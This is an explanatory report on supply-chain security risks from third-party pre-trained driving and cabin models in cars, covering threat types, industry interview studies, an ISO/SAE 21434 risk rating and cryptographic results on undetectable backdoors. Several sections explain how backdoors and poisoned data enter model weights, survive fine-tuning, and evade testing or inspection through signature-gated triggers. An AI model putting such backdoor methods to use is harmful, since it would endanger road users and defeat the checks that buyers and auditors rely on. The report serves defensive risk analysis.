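# Security risks from third-party pre-trained machine-learning models in vehicles

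## How third-party models enter a vehicle

A third-party pre-trained model is a machine-learning model that one organisation trains and another installs in its own product, either unchanged or after adapting it. Carmakers and their suppliers use such models to recognise objects on the road, choose a path through traffic, monitor the driver and answer spoken requests. Buying a model saves a great deal of data and computing, but the buyer cannot inspect it in the usual way. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which engineers cannot read as they would read a program. The training data often stay with the supplier. The supplier, or one of its own suppliers, could therefore deliberately put hidden behaviour into a model, and the buyer might install it without noticing. The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre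 raised this danger in 2021.

Third-party models are partly a familiar software supply chain problem. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) counts AI models and third-party datasets among the external components of a self-driving car, along with ordinary code packages. It describes how the effects of a compromised component can spread from perception to planning and control and end in an unsafe manoeuvre. But models differ from code packages in ways that make the usual defences less effective.

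### Where learned models sit in a car

Traditional software for automated driving works in stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses the car's motion. Engineers can put a learned model into any of these stages, often a different one in each. Another model may monitor the driver. For example, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that comma.ai maintains, includes driver monitoring alongside lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

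An end-to-end model does most of this work in one network. Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is an example. It is open-weight, meaning that outsiders can download the weights, though not necessarily the training data or code. Its inputs are video from several cameras, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, written instructions. According to NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026), the output is a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds and a short text explaining the manoeuvre. NVIDIA promotes this text as a way to audit decisions. Auditors would want something like it because an end-to-end model has fewer intermediate results to check than a staged system.

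How much harm a faulty model can do depends on who else is driving. The engineering body SAE defines six levels of automation:

- At Level 0 the driver does everything.
- At Level 1 the car helps with one thing, such as keeping its distance from the car ahead.
- At Level 2 it steers and controls speed together, but the driver must supervise throughout.
- At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions and may ask the driver to take over.
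- At Level 4 it needs no human within a defined area or set of conditions.
- Level 5 would remove those limits.

Haque and colleagues place most recent cars at Level 2 or 3 and Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4. A Level 2 driver may catch a model's mistake if there is time, but an empty robotaxi has no one aboard to do so. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo for Level 4 driving.

Third-party language models are already in use in car cabins. The voice assistant in BMW's iX3 is a large language model that uses Amazon's Alexa+ architecture, and BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* describes it as able to operate vehicle functions and answer general questions. BMW introduced it in Germany in mid-April 2026. Cars that had already left the factory were to get it by software update from the end of May, according to BMW Group's *BMW bringt KI-gestützte Sprachinteraktion erstmals auf Deutsch* (2026).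 In China, BMW uses a different assistant, developed with local partners including the AI company DeepSeek, according to BMW Group's *The Start of a New Era* (2026). The same BMW operating system therefore depends on different upstream models in different markets, so BMW cannot simply apply a security review of the German assistant to the Chinese one.

The same carmaker also uses outside models for driving. BMW Group's *In China and for China* (2025) announced a partnership with Momenta, a Chinese developer of driver assistance. By April 2026, BMW Group had described the resulting system as locally trained end-to-end AI, due in 12 BMW car models in China by the end of 2027. BMW calls this co-development, an arrangement that probably gives it a closer view of the AI model than simply buying it would. None of these announcements names a model version or describes training data, though such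 detail would be unexpected in a press release.

### Who supplies what, and who can see it

Half a dozen organisations may be involved between the first recording of a street and the finished car. A tier-1 supplier sells to the carmaker, and a tier-2 supplier sells to the tier-1. The table shows a typical arrangement, but contracts vary, and a carmaker with a strong software team may bypass several of these organisations by downloading a model itself.

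| Party | What it contributes | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset owner or labelling firm | Driving video and labels | Its own recordings and labels | What a model later learns from them |
| Base-model developer | A general model of images and language | Its own data, training code and weights | Which products end up using the model |
| Driving-model developer | The base model after further training on driving | Its own driving data, the weights before and after | The base model's data, unless it trained that model too |
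| Tier-2 supplier | A component such as perception software | The weights it downloaded or licensed, its own added data | Upstream data and training history |
| Tier-1 supplier | A complete unit such as a driver-assistance computer | The unit's inputs and outputs, the tier-2's documents | Often the weights, sometimes the name of the parent model |
| Carmaker | The vehicle | Test results, supplier documents, data from its fleet | Most of the above, unless the contract grants access |

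No single party sees the whole supply chain. Those who know the training data best know the least about where the model will be used. The carmaker knows exactly where it will be used but may have little more than test results and paperwork to judge it by. A voice assistant that runs on the supplier's servers is even harder to inspect, because the supplier can replace the model without ever giving the carmaker a file.

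Alpamayo is unusually open, but most of its training data is still not public. The model card for the largest version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists the parent model (NVIDIA's own Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner), the size, the licence and the tested hardware. It describes the training data only in aggregate, as roughly 115,000 hours of multi-camera video and 3.7 million reasoning traces, which are short texts linking a driving decision to its causes. A downloader cannot check the video itself for anything odd. For the earlier Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA published a subset of the data in a 1,727-hour collection, so at most about 2 percent of that model's 80,000 hours of training data is public.

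*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, similarly criticizes Alpamayo 1, which came with weights and the code to run it but without the training data or training recipe. KE:SAI then released its own driving model with the full recipe. The model has 68 million weights, trains in under a day on one eight-processor machine, and beats Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim. Although this result comes from a simulator rather than a real car, it suggests that the secrecy around driving models is more a commercial choice than a technical necessity.

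Third-party models can also influence a vehicle through training labels, which are easily overlooked. NVIDIA offers developers a pipeline that writes reasoning labels for raw driving clips without a human annotator. Developers can choose the labeling model, which can be a hosted service or a local copy of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A carmaker that uses only video from its own fleet could therefore still train on the output of a third-party model, even though that model is not in the finished product.

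### From a downloaded file to a chip

NVIDIA launched the Alpamayo family at CES, the Las Vegas technology show, on 5 January 2026, with a model of 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) (NVIDIA, 2026). It intended developers to adapt this model and use it as a teacher for smaller models, which would run in the car instead. NVIDIA said JLR, Lucid and Uber were "showing interest". On 4 August, it released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, under a permissive licence called OpenMDW-1.1. NVIDIA applied the same licence to the whole family, so carmakers and suppliers may now adapt any of the models and sell or share the result without asking permission. A downloaded model goes through four operations before it runs on a chip.

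**Pre-training** is the expensive stage, and the supplier does it. The supplier gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode the patterns in the examples, including any that someone planted.

**Fine-tuning** continues training from the supplier's weights, using the buyer's own data. Very little data may be enough. NVIDIA (2026) improved the accuracy of a driving model's paths on mining terrain by fine-tuning it on 60 scenarios. Needing so little data makes pre-trained models commercially attractive, but it also means that nearly everything in the weights dates from before the buyer was involved.

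**Distillation** trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It is needed because a large model can require more memory than a car's computer has. Alpamayo 2 Super took up about 76 gigabytes in NVIDIA's seven-camera measurement, while the company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the average distance between its outputs and the teacher's over many driving clips. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* mentions two forms. Output supervision trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, and feature supervision trains it to match the teacher's internal signals as well. Both treat the teacher's behaviour as correct, so the training doesn't distinguish the teacher's good habits from its bad ones.

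**Quantisation** stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Converting them from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the file size and rounds each weight to the nearest of 256 available values, down from 65,536. Engineers first run sample inputs through the model to choose a scale that loses as little information as possible. They then convert the model to a common exchange format and compile it for the target chip.

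For most of 2026, NVIDIA's plan was for customers to keep the large model in the cloud and distil their own smaller student models for the car. Its August fact sheet still said that Alpamayo should not be described as running in vehicles. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced the company's own distilled model for the in-car computer, Alpamayo 2 Edge. This open model has about 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a planned path, during which a car at 130 km/h travels six or seven metres. *英伟达博客发声*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone), reports that NVIDIA used Alpamayo 2 Super to generate the reasoning labels and then distilled it into Edge. The article cautions that such labels may pass on the teacher model's biases.

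With Edge, the file a carmaker downloads can be nearly the same as the one that drives the car. The carmaker is also one step further from the original data, because Edge is distilled from another model whose training set the carmaker never saw. To save computing time, Edge generates reasoning text only when the situation seems to require it, so an auditor gets less text than before, and little or none for routine driving.

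Fine-tuning, quantising and compiling a model each produce a new file. A matching checksum or digital signature proves that nobody altered the download in transit, but it will no longer match once the buyer fine-tunes or quantises the weights. Likewise, a test on the cloud version is only indirect evidence about the compiled version in the car. NVIDIA tells users that integrating its model requires further testing on data from their own use case.

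It is unclear how much of this is in vehicles on the road. NVIDIA counted more than 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo models by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, who directs its autonomous-vehicle research, has warned against equating downloads with production use. At the time, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Why weights are not like source code

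If a car running conventional software ignored stop signs that had a yellow sticker on them, an engineer would find the faulty condition in the rule that handles signs and change it, and a colleague would review the changed lines. A machine-learning model has no separate rule for stop signs. Its response to them is spread over millions of weights, which also help it recognise lorries and judge distances. An engineer could read every weight without learning why the sticker makes the car ignore the sign.

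Repairing a model has the same difficulty. The usual remedy is more training, which changes many weights at once and may disrupt behaviour that was fine before. In one small, benign example, NVIDIA trained a version of Edge on off-road driving and then combined it with the original road model, using a learned switch between the two. The combination cut the error in off-road paths by 13.0 percent "while recovering 5.6% of on-road accuracy", which implies that the off-road training had reduced on-road accuracy. Anyone who retrains a model to remove one fault has to test it again for all the others.

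About three weeks after its release for cars, Edge had become the starting point for NVIDIA models that steer humanoid robots, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles. When a shared code library has a fault, its maintainers publish a correction and its users rebuild, but correcting a teacher model does not fix the students already distilled from it. Each developer would first have to find out that its product descends from that teacher, then distil, quantise and validate again.

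OpenMDW-1.1 requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep the licence text and the notices of origin. But NVIDIA states that distilled models need no further permission and that the model's outputs carry no licence conditions. A distilled model trained only on those outputs contains none of the original's files, so a tier-2 supplier could apparently sell it under this licence without mentioning the original.

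NVIDIA also recommends using the same Alpamayo model as a teacher, a labeller of training data and a critic that grades smaller models. This is convenient and perhaps sensible for ordinary development, but it is a weak arrangement for security because a critic that shares the teacher's blind spot will not penalise a student model for learning it.

### Five problems that are easy to confuse

People use "compromised model" to describe several different problems. Malicious code, backdoors and poisoned data enter through the supply chain. Adversarial inputs reach the model while the vehicle is on the road, and ordinary errors occur without an attacker.

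*Malicious code in a model file* is conventional malware. Some model file formats, notably those based on Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. It would likely infect a developer's workstation or a build server before the model reaches a car. Safer formats hold only numbers and a description of their layout, and NVIDIA publishes Alpamayo weights in one of these, safetensors. This keeps executable code out of the weights file, but the separate program that a user must run to load the model could still be malicious, and the weights could still make the model behave harmfully.

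A *backdoor in the weights* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, an attacker could train a model to ignore stop signs that have a yellow sticker and to treat all others correctly. A virus scanner would not find this backdoor because it contains no code, and tests without the sticker would not reveal it. Anyone who can alter the weights before the buyer receives them could add a backdoor, including a dishonest employee, an intruder or the supplier itself.

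*Poisoning training data* is one way to put a backdoor in a model. The attacker adds altered examples to the data without touching the model itself, for instance a few hundred pictures of stop signs with stickers on them, labelled "speed limit". The developer then unknowingly trains the backdoor into a model that otherwise works normally. Poisoning can also make a model worse at a task in general, such as detecting cyclists. Because many parties handle the data, the attack is open to people with no access to the developer's systems, including whoever controls a model used to label the data.

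An *adversarial input* misleads a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a pattern that the existing weights misclassify and puts it on a sign or projects it onto the road. The pattern can look like a backdoor trigger, but the attacker finds it after the model has been trained, and it exploits a weakness that training left by accident. The supply chain contributes only indirectly. Open weights give an attacker a copy to practise on, and a pattern that fools a parent model may also fool models derived from it.

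An *ordinary model error* is an unintended failure, for example on an overturned lorry of a kind missing from the training data. Like a backdoor, it can pass from a teacher model to a student model. But nobody knows when an ordinary error will occur, which greatly changes how its risk is estimated. An error that occurs once in ten million kilometres will keep roughly that rate on similar roads, whereas a backdoor that never appears in testing can affect every car in a fleet on the same afternoon if the person who planted it deploys the trigger.

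After a crash, these cases can look alike. The log of a car that drove past a stop sign would show a missed sign, and perhaps a sticker, in each case. To tell a planted trigger from an unlucky pattern, an investigator would need the model's weights, their earlier versions and preferably the training data. Because of how the supply chain is usually divided, the carmaker does not have most of these.

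## What risk analysts and automotive engineers report

In February 2021, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a study of how attackers might exploit the AI in highly automated cars. Dede, Hamon and colleagues wrote that AI had added opaque learning algorithms, dedicated AI modules and third-party pre-trained models to the automotive supply chain. They discuss supply chains for about a page, and most of the study concerns attacks on cars already on the road. It appeared almost five years before NVIDIA released Alpamayo, so it is now mainly a record of what European officials expected.

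The six authors, three from each body, reviewed the research literature, identified the AI techniques behind each driving function, and wrote attack scenarios for cars at Levels 4 and 5. Eight experts reviewed the text, including one from the parts maker Continental but none from a carmaker. The authors also trained a traffic-sign detector and fooled it with two kinds of adversarial input, rather than with backdoors. Small changes across a whole image made it detect more than 100 signs in a scene that contained two. A sticker-like patch on a "keep right" sign made it misclassify the sign as "priority road".

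The five attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the ratings are the authors' own judgement.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Impact | Spread to other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs and markings | Puts stickers, paint or projected light on a sign or lane line so that cars misread it | Medium to high | Low |
| Interference with planning | Enters the car's internal network, for instance through a flaw in the dashboard computer, and slightly changes what the planning model receives | High | High |
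| Poisoned fleet data | Puts up fake stop signs that read "SHOP" until the carmaker teaches its model to ignore them, then changes the T on real stop signs to an H | High | Medium |
| Rogue update | Breaks into the carmaker's servers, or works there, and sends the fleet a model that misses pedestrians | High to crucial | High |
| Jammed or faked signals | Blocks sensors and radio links, or broadcasts false satellite positions | High to crucial | High |

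None of these involves a carmaker buying a compromised model. The "SHOP" signs are the closest in method, because the attacker teaches the model a harmful exception and exploits it later, while the rogue update is the closest in reach. A backdoored encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers for later parts to use) could combine that method and reach. As one countermeasure against rogue updates, Dede and colleagues advise checking that software is authentic and unaltered before installing it, but an encoder backdoored by its own supplier would pass this check.

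According to the page on supply chains, backdoors are hard to check for because AI models are complex, and developers widely use pre-trained models from the internet with no guarantee of their origin. The industry's structure adds to the difficulty because most carmakers install dozens of control units from several outside manufacturers, although some newcomers such as Tesla integrate their own. Dede and colleagues suggest running the most critical AI functions on secure embedded components, much as protected hardware already handles cryptography. That could stop an intruder from altering a model inside the car, but it would equally protect a model that already contained a backdoor.

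Their five supply-chain recommendations are general and do not say what a carmaker should test or which documents it should demand. They call for an AI security policy that covers third-party providers, governance to enforce it, monitoring of AI risks, a security culture among all the companies involved, and compliance with vehicle regulations throughout the chain. Their advice on validation is a little more concrete. They recommend assessing models throughout their life and keeping audit trails so that investigators can later reconstruct a decision.

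The recommendation about regulation has made the most progress. The 2021 page on supply chains cites UN Regulation No. 155 as a draft, but the regulation now requires a cybersecurity management system and a vehicle-level risk assessment for type approval, which is official permission to sell a vehicle model (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). ISO/SAE 21434 now also provides a standard method for the risk assessments that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre recommended. Neither document is specific to AI. There is much less evidence of the AI-specific recommendations, such as a security policy for third-party models, in what companies have since told researchers.

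### What engineers said about buying models

The most detailed account of how carmakers and suppliers deal with each other over learned models comes from a Swedish interview study. Between December 2021 and April 2022, researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from three international carmakers, one supplier and one data-labelling company. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports what the interviewees said about data, labels and business relations, and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) covers requirements. Both papers use the same interviews, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

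The interviewers asked about quality and safety, not attackers. The answers matter for security because a company that struggles to specify or trace a model's ordinary behaviour is poorly placed to find behaviour that someone has hidden.

Interviewees bluntly criticized conventional contracts. One said that a purchasing manager's dream, in which the carmaker writes a specification, sends it to five vendors and picks the cheapest, was already hard to achieve with ordinary software and close to impossible with learned models. The interviewee's company had chosen suppliers it could talk to and adapt with, without renegotiating the commercial terms each time, rather than simply taking the lowest price or the best accuracy. Another interviewee said that a normal supplier shows its development work only at on-site joint reviews, because the work is its intellectual property.

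Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend partnerships in place of conventional sourcing. This is probably better for security overall because the carmaker sees more of the supplier's work, although a looser contract gives it fewer terms to enforce. Partnerships don't help much with a downloaded open-weight model, whose developer may not know that the carmaker is using it.

Carmakers and suppliers also struggled to define a successful model. One engineer received requirements as abstract as never missing a pedestrian. A colleague in the same session said that carmakers pressed suppliers for better-defined quality metrics, which the suppliers found very hard to produce. Another participant, whom Habibullah and colleagues quote, asked whether a detector with 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision would be good enough. Such a detector finds every pedestrian, but half of its detections are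 false, so a car that relied on it would repeatedly brake for no reason. Sometimes a client's requirements were clear but impossible to meet with the data the client had sent. If buyer and seller cannot agree on a pass mark for ordinary roads, they will find it even harder to agree on an acceptance test for hidden behaviour.

Inconsistent labels were a particular weakness. One interviewee said the same type of object was labelled differently from one image to the next because hundreds of annotators had read the instructions differently. At a later workshop with 25 people from the industry, participants ranked consistency as the most pressing labelling problem. A few hundred deliberately wrong labels might not look unusual in a dataset with such inconsistent labels.

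Seven of the 19 interviewees raised traceability, the ability to follow a fault or a requirement back to its source. One said that when a function performs badly, it is hard to find the responsible module because each may work properly alone and fail only in combination. Another wanted a record of exactly which data each model was trained on, and described complete traceability as "something we aim for". This interviewee was talking about their company's own models. The record for a purchased model would also have to cover the supplier's data and any parent model.

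An engineer also explained how redundancy makes safety targets achievable. Several algorithms, using different sensors, look for the same pedestrian in parallel and are very unlikely to all miss. This depends on the algorithms failing for different reasons. Two camera detectors that a supplier fine-tuned from the same encoder could share a backdoor, and the second would then add less protection than expected.

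The carmakers did not think they could leave all responsibility to the supplier. "It's not good enough to just believe what our supplier says", one interviewee said, and the researchers took this as a concern about litigation. The company would have to show due diligence, including what data had gone into the system. When workshop participants voted on business matters, transparency came second with 20 percent of the votes, behind shared tools with 22 percent, while contracts got 7 percent.

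The researchers recruited interviewees through open calls, their own contacts and recommendations from participants. They argue that Sweden represents the industry well because its carmakers are international companies or are owned by them. That is plausible for perception software in early 2022, but the interviews are weaker evidence about how carmakers handle the open-weight driving models of 2026.

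### How much buyers can see

More recent evidence comes from *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). It combines desk research, a multiple-choice survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, and a workshop with 17 people in September 2025. The survey covered the automotive and transport sector among others, but the named organisations include Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group, and no carmaker.

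Of the 18 respondents, 14 (78 percent) had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, though some of them may have worked for the same organisation. Five (28 percent) said that their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate for any industry, but they show that even security-minded organisations often don't know what their AI is made of.

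Plexal and GCSCC list pre-trained models among eleven "grey zones", where control or accountability is unclear, because a buyer inherits the model's behaviour without fully understanding it. They describe three ways a backdoor can enter a model. A data provider may supply poisoned examples, an attacker may upload a poisoned model to a public repository, or someone may corrupt the data used for fine-tuning, possibly after the model has passed its safety checks. Exposure also depends on how an organisation obtains its AI. GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain* distinguishes between training a model in-house, hosting a pre-trained one and calling a model on someone else's servers, though a single carmaker may do all three.

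The backdoor routes are constructed examples with no named victim. Plexal and GCSCC cite actual incidents from 2018 to 2025 that involve malware, compromised software packages and a leaked model, but none involves a backdoor in a model's weights. Dede and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the known threats to AI in cars came from theory and controlled experiments.

Experts and practitioners can identify gaps in practice and plausible attack routes, but they cannot say how often attackers use those routes. Nobody at a workshop would know about a backdoor that has never been triggered, and a participant who knew of a backdoor might not be free to mention it.

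The remedies in the 2026 report include better education, assurance standards, clearer accountability and AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the models, data and code behind an AI component. Much of this repeats what ENISA and the Joint Research Centre asked for five years earlier, which suggests that organisations in general had made little progress.

### Rating a bought encoder

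A carmaker has to rate the risk even without knowing how common such attacks are. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a procedure for this called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard does not require a particular rating method, but it offers example tables, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces. The case below uses those tables with illustrative ratings.

Suppose a tier-2 supplier downloads an open-weight image encoder and fine-tunes it to detect pedestrians, and a tier-1 supplier builds the result into an automatic emergency-braking system. The *asset* is the encoder's weights, whose integrity needs protection. The *damage scenario* is that the car fails to brake and kills a pedestrian. The *threat scenario* is that someone upstream has trained the encoder to overlook any pedestrian near a certain pattern.

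Analysts rate *impact* as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They rate a death as severe. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that they derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars.

The next step is to set out the *attack paths*, the sequences of steps that would bring the threat about. In one, the attacker adds a backdoor to a copy of the public encoder and uploads it under a convincing name, and the tier-2 supplier downloads the wrong file. In another, the attacker breaks into the developer's systems and alters the original. In both cases, the backdoor must survive fine-tuning, which has to be tested by experiment, and then quantisation. It must also pass the tests at both suppliers and the carmaker. Finally, the attacker places the pattern beside a road.

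*Feasibility* is how easy an attack path is to carry out. One of the standard's example methods adds up points for five factors, and a harder attack gets more points.

| Factor | Altered copy | Break-in at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
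| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **14** | **24** |
| **Feasibility** | **Medium** | **Low** |

A total of 13 points or fewer means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. When several paths lead to the same threat, the easiest one determines the rating, so the feasibility here is medium.

The *risk value* comes from a matrix of impact and feasibility and runs from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, the value is 2 at very low feasibility, 3 at low, 4 at medium and 5 at high. The encoder therefore gets a 4. The carmaker can use this value to rank the threat against others, but not to predict how likely an attack is. *Risk Assessment Graphs* avoids calling feasibility a "probability" for much the same reason.

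The last step is *treatment*. The carmaker can avoid the risk by not using the encoder, share it through a contract or insurance, reduce it, or accept it. A cheap way to reduce it is to have the tier-2 supplier download only from the developer and verify the file's digital signature. This prevents the attack through the altered copy but not the break-in, and the risk value falls from 4 to 3. The carmaker can justify the remaining risk in its cybersecurity case, a written argument for the product's security. ISO/SAE 21434 recommends such a case, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026).

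### Where the rating strains

The signature check would not stop a dishonest employee at the developer, because the signature on the backdoored file would be genuine. This person needs no break-in, so the window of opportunity is unlimited. With this attacker, the total drops back to 14 and the risk value returns to 4.

Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in hardware attacks. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a control unit's check on its start-up or update software. This attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's access and whether someone had already published the technique. Their method deliberately excludes supply-chain tampering, where the attacker's opportunities and the available evidence differ. But the factors that make their ratings unstable also appear in the encoder case.

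Elapsed time covers finding a weakness and developing and applying an attack. An upstream attacker might spend three weeks on the backdoor, then wait four years for vehicles with the encoder to reach the road. If the wait counts, the altered copy scores 19 points for time instead of 4, for a total of 29. The wait alone then makes feasibility very low and the risk value 2.

Counting the attacker's work only from the day of the assessment gives the opposite result. If the backdoor is already in the file, the attacker only has to print the trigger pattern and put it up, which takes an unskilled person less than a day. Even if the analyst treats the trigger as strictly confidential knowledge, which adds 11 points, feasibility is high and the risk value is 5. A TARA rates how hard an attack would be, but the buyer of an encoder also needs to know whether someone has already carried out most of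 it.

Breier and Hou advise rating a hardware attack by how hard it is for someone copying a published method, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade. If a published method lets a merely proficient attacker make the altered copy, the total falls to 11 and the risk value rises to 5. That approach is sensible for a future model update, but a method published in 2026 doesn't affect who could have tampered with an encoder downloaded in 2024. For that encoder, the analyst would need to reconstruct what attackers knew at the time.

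The impact scale has a different limitation, which is that its highest rating, severe, already applies to a single death. A backdoor that works in every car of a fleet can therefore score no higher than a fault that kills one person. For hardware, Breier and Hou address this by asking separately whether an attack's result extends beyond the unit attacked. The result of an attack on a shared encoder nearly always would.

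It is also doubtful whether one number can describe the attacker's effort. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) built a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning models, focusing on autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value could represent this effort, and used four that an analyst has to interpret separately. A TARA needs one rating for its matrix, so it combines such values into a total that hides the differences between them.

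The most useful idea to borrow from hardware security may be Breier and Hou's rule that a product gets no credit for resisting an attack until the required evidence exists. A description of its protections is not enough. If the impact is major or severe and the result extends beyond one unit, they accept only test results from hardware and software representative of production, and the assessment team must be able to review those results. By that standard, an encoder supplier's assurance that it guards its training servers would not improve the rating.

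It is harder to produce evidence that an encoder is secure than that a chip is. A laboratory can attack a chip with the same equipment a criminal would use and report how often the attacks succeeded. Someone testing an encoder for a backdoor does not know what triggers it, so the test may find nothing only because it did not include the right trigger, such as a particular sticker.

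## What theory says about inspecting and testing a model

A carmaker that cannot guess a backdoor's trigger can still test the model on a huge number of ordinary scenes or have someone study its weights. Statistics and cryptography limit what either approach can establish. The statistical limit is simple and applies to every model. The cryptographic results are more worrying, but the strongest of them concern networks that are very different from a driving model.

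### A definition

Let H be the model an honest developer would have trained and B the backdoored one. On almost every ordinary input x, B(x) = H(x). On x′, a version of x that carries the trigger, B gives the answer the attacker wants.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains the backdoored model, B, and also outputs a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into an x′ that lies within a fixed distance of x but gets the opposite classification. For a pedestrian detector, x could be a camera frame with a person in it, and x′ the same frame with some pixel values changed so that the detector reports nobody. The change can be different for every x, so a sticker that works on any stop sign is a special case.

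The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell models like B from models like H noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition compares B with the output of a particular honest training procedure, which may be imperfect, so B may make as many ordinary mistakes as H does.

### What a clean test shows

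Suppose a tester runs a model on n independent clips and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

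The bound holds only for the mix of clips tested. Suppose the trigger is an odd pattern that appears by chance in one clip in ten million.

| Clean clips | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that no clip contained the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 99% |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 90% |
| 10 million | 0.3 per million | 37% |
| 30 million | 0.1 per million | 5% |

After a million clean clips, the bound of three per million is correct, since the true rate is one in ten million. But the attacker can paint the pattern at a busy junction, which raises the rate there to every passing car.

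If the attacker invents a symbol that exists nowhere else, no amount of ordinary driving will reveal the backdoor, and the 3/n bound does not limit how often the model fails when the symbol is present. Adding artificial stickers to the clips extends the bound only to those kinds of sticker.

Real test programmes perform somewhat worse than the table shows. Clips from one drive share a road, a camera and the weather, so ten thousand of them provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent clips. If the trigger appears once in thirty million clips, the tester sees a single unexplained miss, which looks like an ordinary model error.

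### A tester who can only run the model

A carmaker that buys a sealed unit can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that a tester with only this access can always be fooled, whatever the type of model.

 

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor. The attacker divides the input values into, for example, 2,048 groups and adds a small circuit to the network. The circuit controls the output only if the signs of the values in every group match a secret pattern. An input matches by accident with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, or about one in 10⁶¹⁶, so random testing has almost no chance of finding the backdoor. An attacker who knows the pattern, however, can make any input match by changing about 2,000 values, out of around six million in a high-definition colour frame.

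Anyone who reads the network can find this secret pattern, so the full construction replaces it with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a private key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. The attacker builds only the checker into the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's output only if the signature is valid. Without the private key, no efficient method can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on the same assumption.

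The signature also stops other people from triggering the backdoor in new scenes. An investigator who recovered a triggered frame from a crashed car could replay it, but could not use it to work out a trigger for a different scene.

The construction does not hide the checker from an auditor with access to the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspecting them. An auditor who found the checker would know that the model had a backdoor but still could not trigger it.

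Further training may leave the checker intact. Ordinary training examples never contain a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the design they produce no gradient (the signal used to adjust each weight) inside the checker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed how to freeze a whole network by running three copies in parallel and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then doesn't affect the output, so gradient-based training changes nothing. A tier-2 supplier would probably notice the freeze, because its own fine-tuning would fail too.

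### A tester who holds the weights

The theorems on white-box undetectability assume that the auditor has the architecture, every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than undetectability under query access alone, because the auditor can also run every test that needs only queries.

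The main proof covers a network with one hidden layer, known as random Fourier features. Honest training draws many random vectors g from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) for each, where x is the input and b is a random shift. It keeps these vectors fixed and learns only the weight of each cosine in a sum. The sign of that sum is the classification.

The attacker tampers only with the random draw. They choose a secret vector s and draw each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum and therefore changes the classification.

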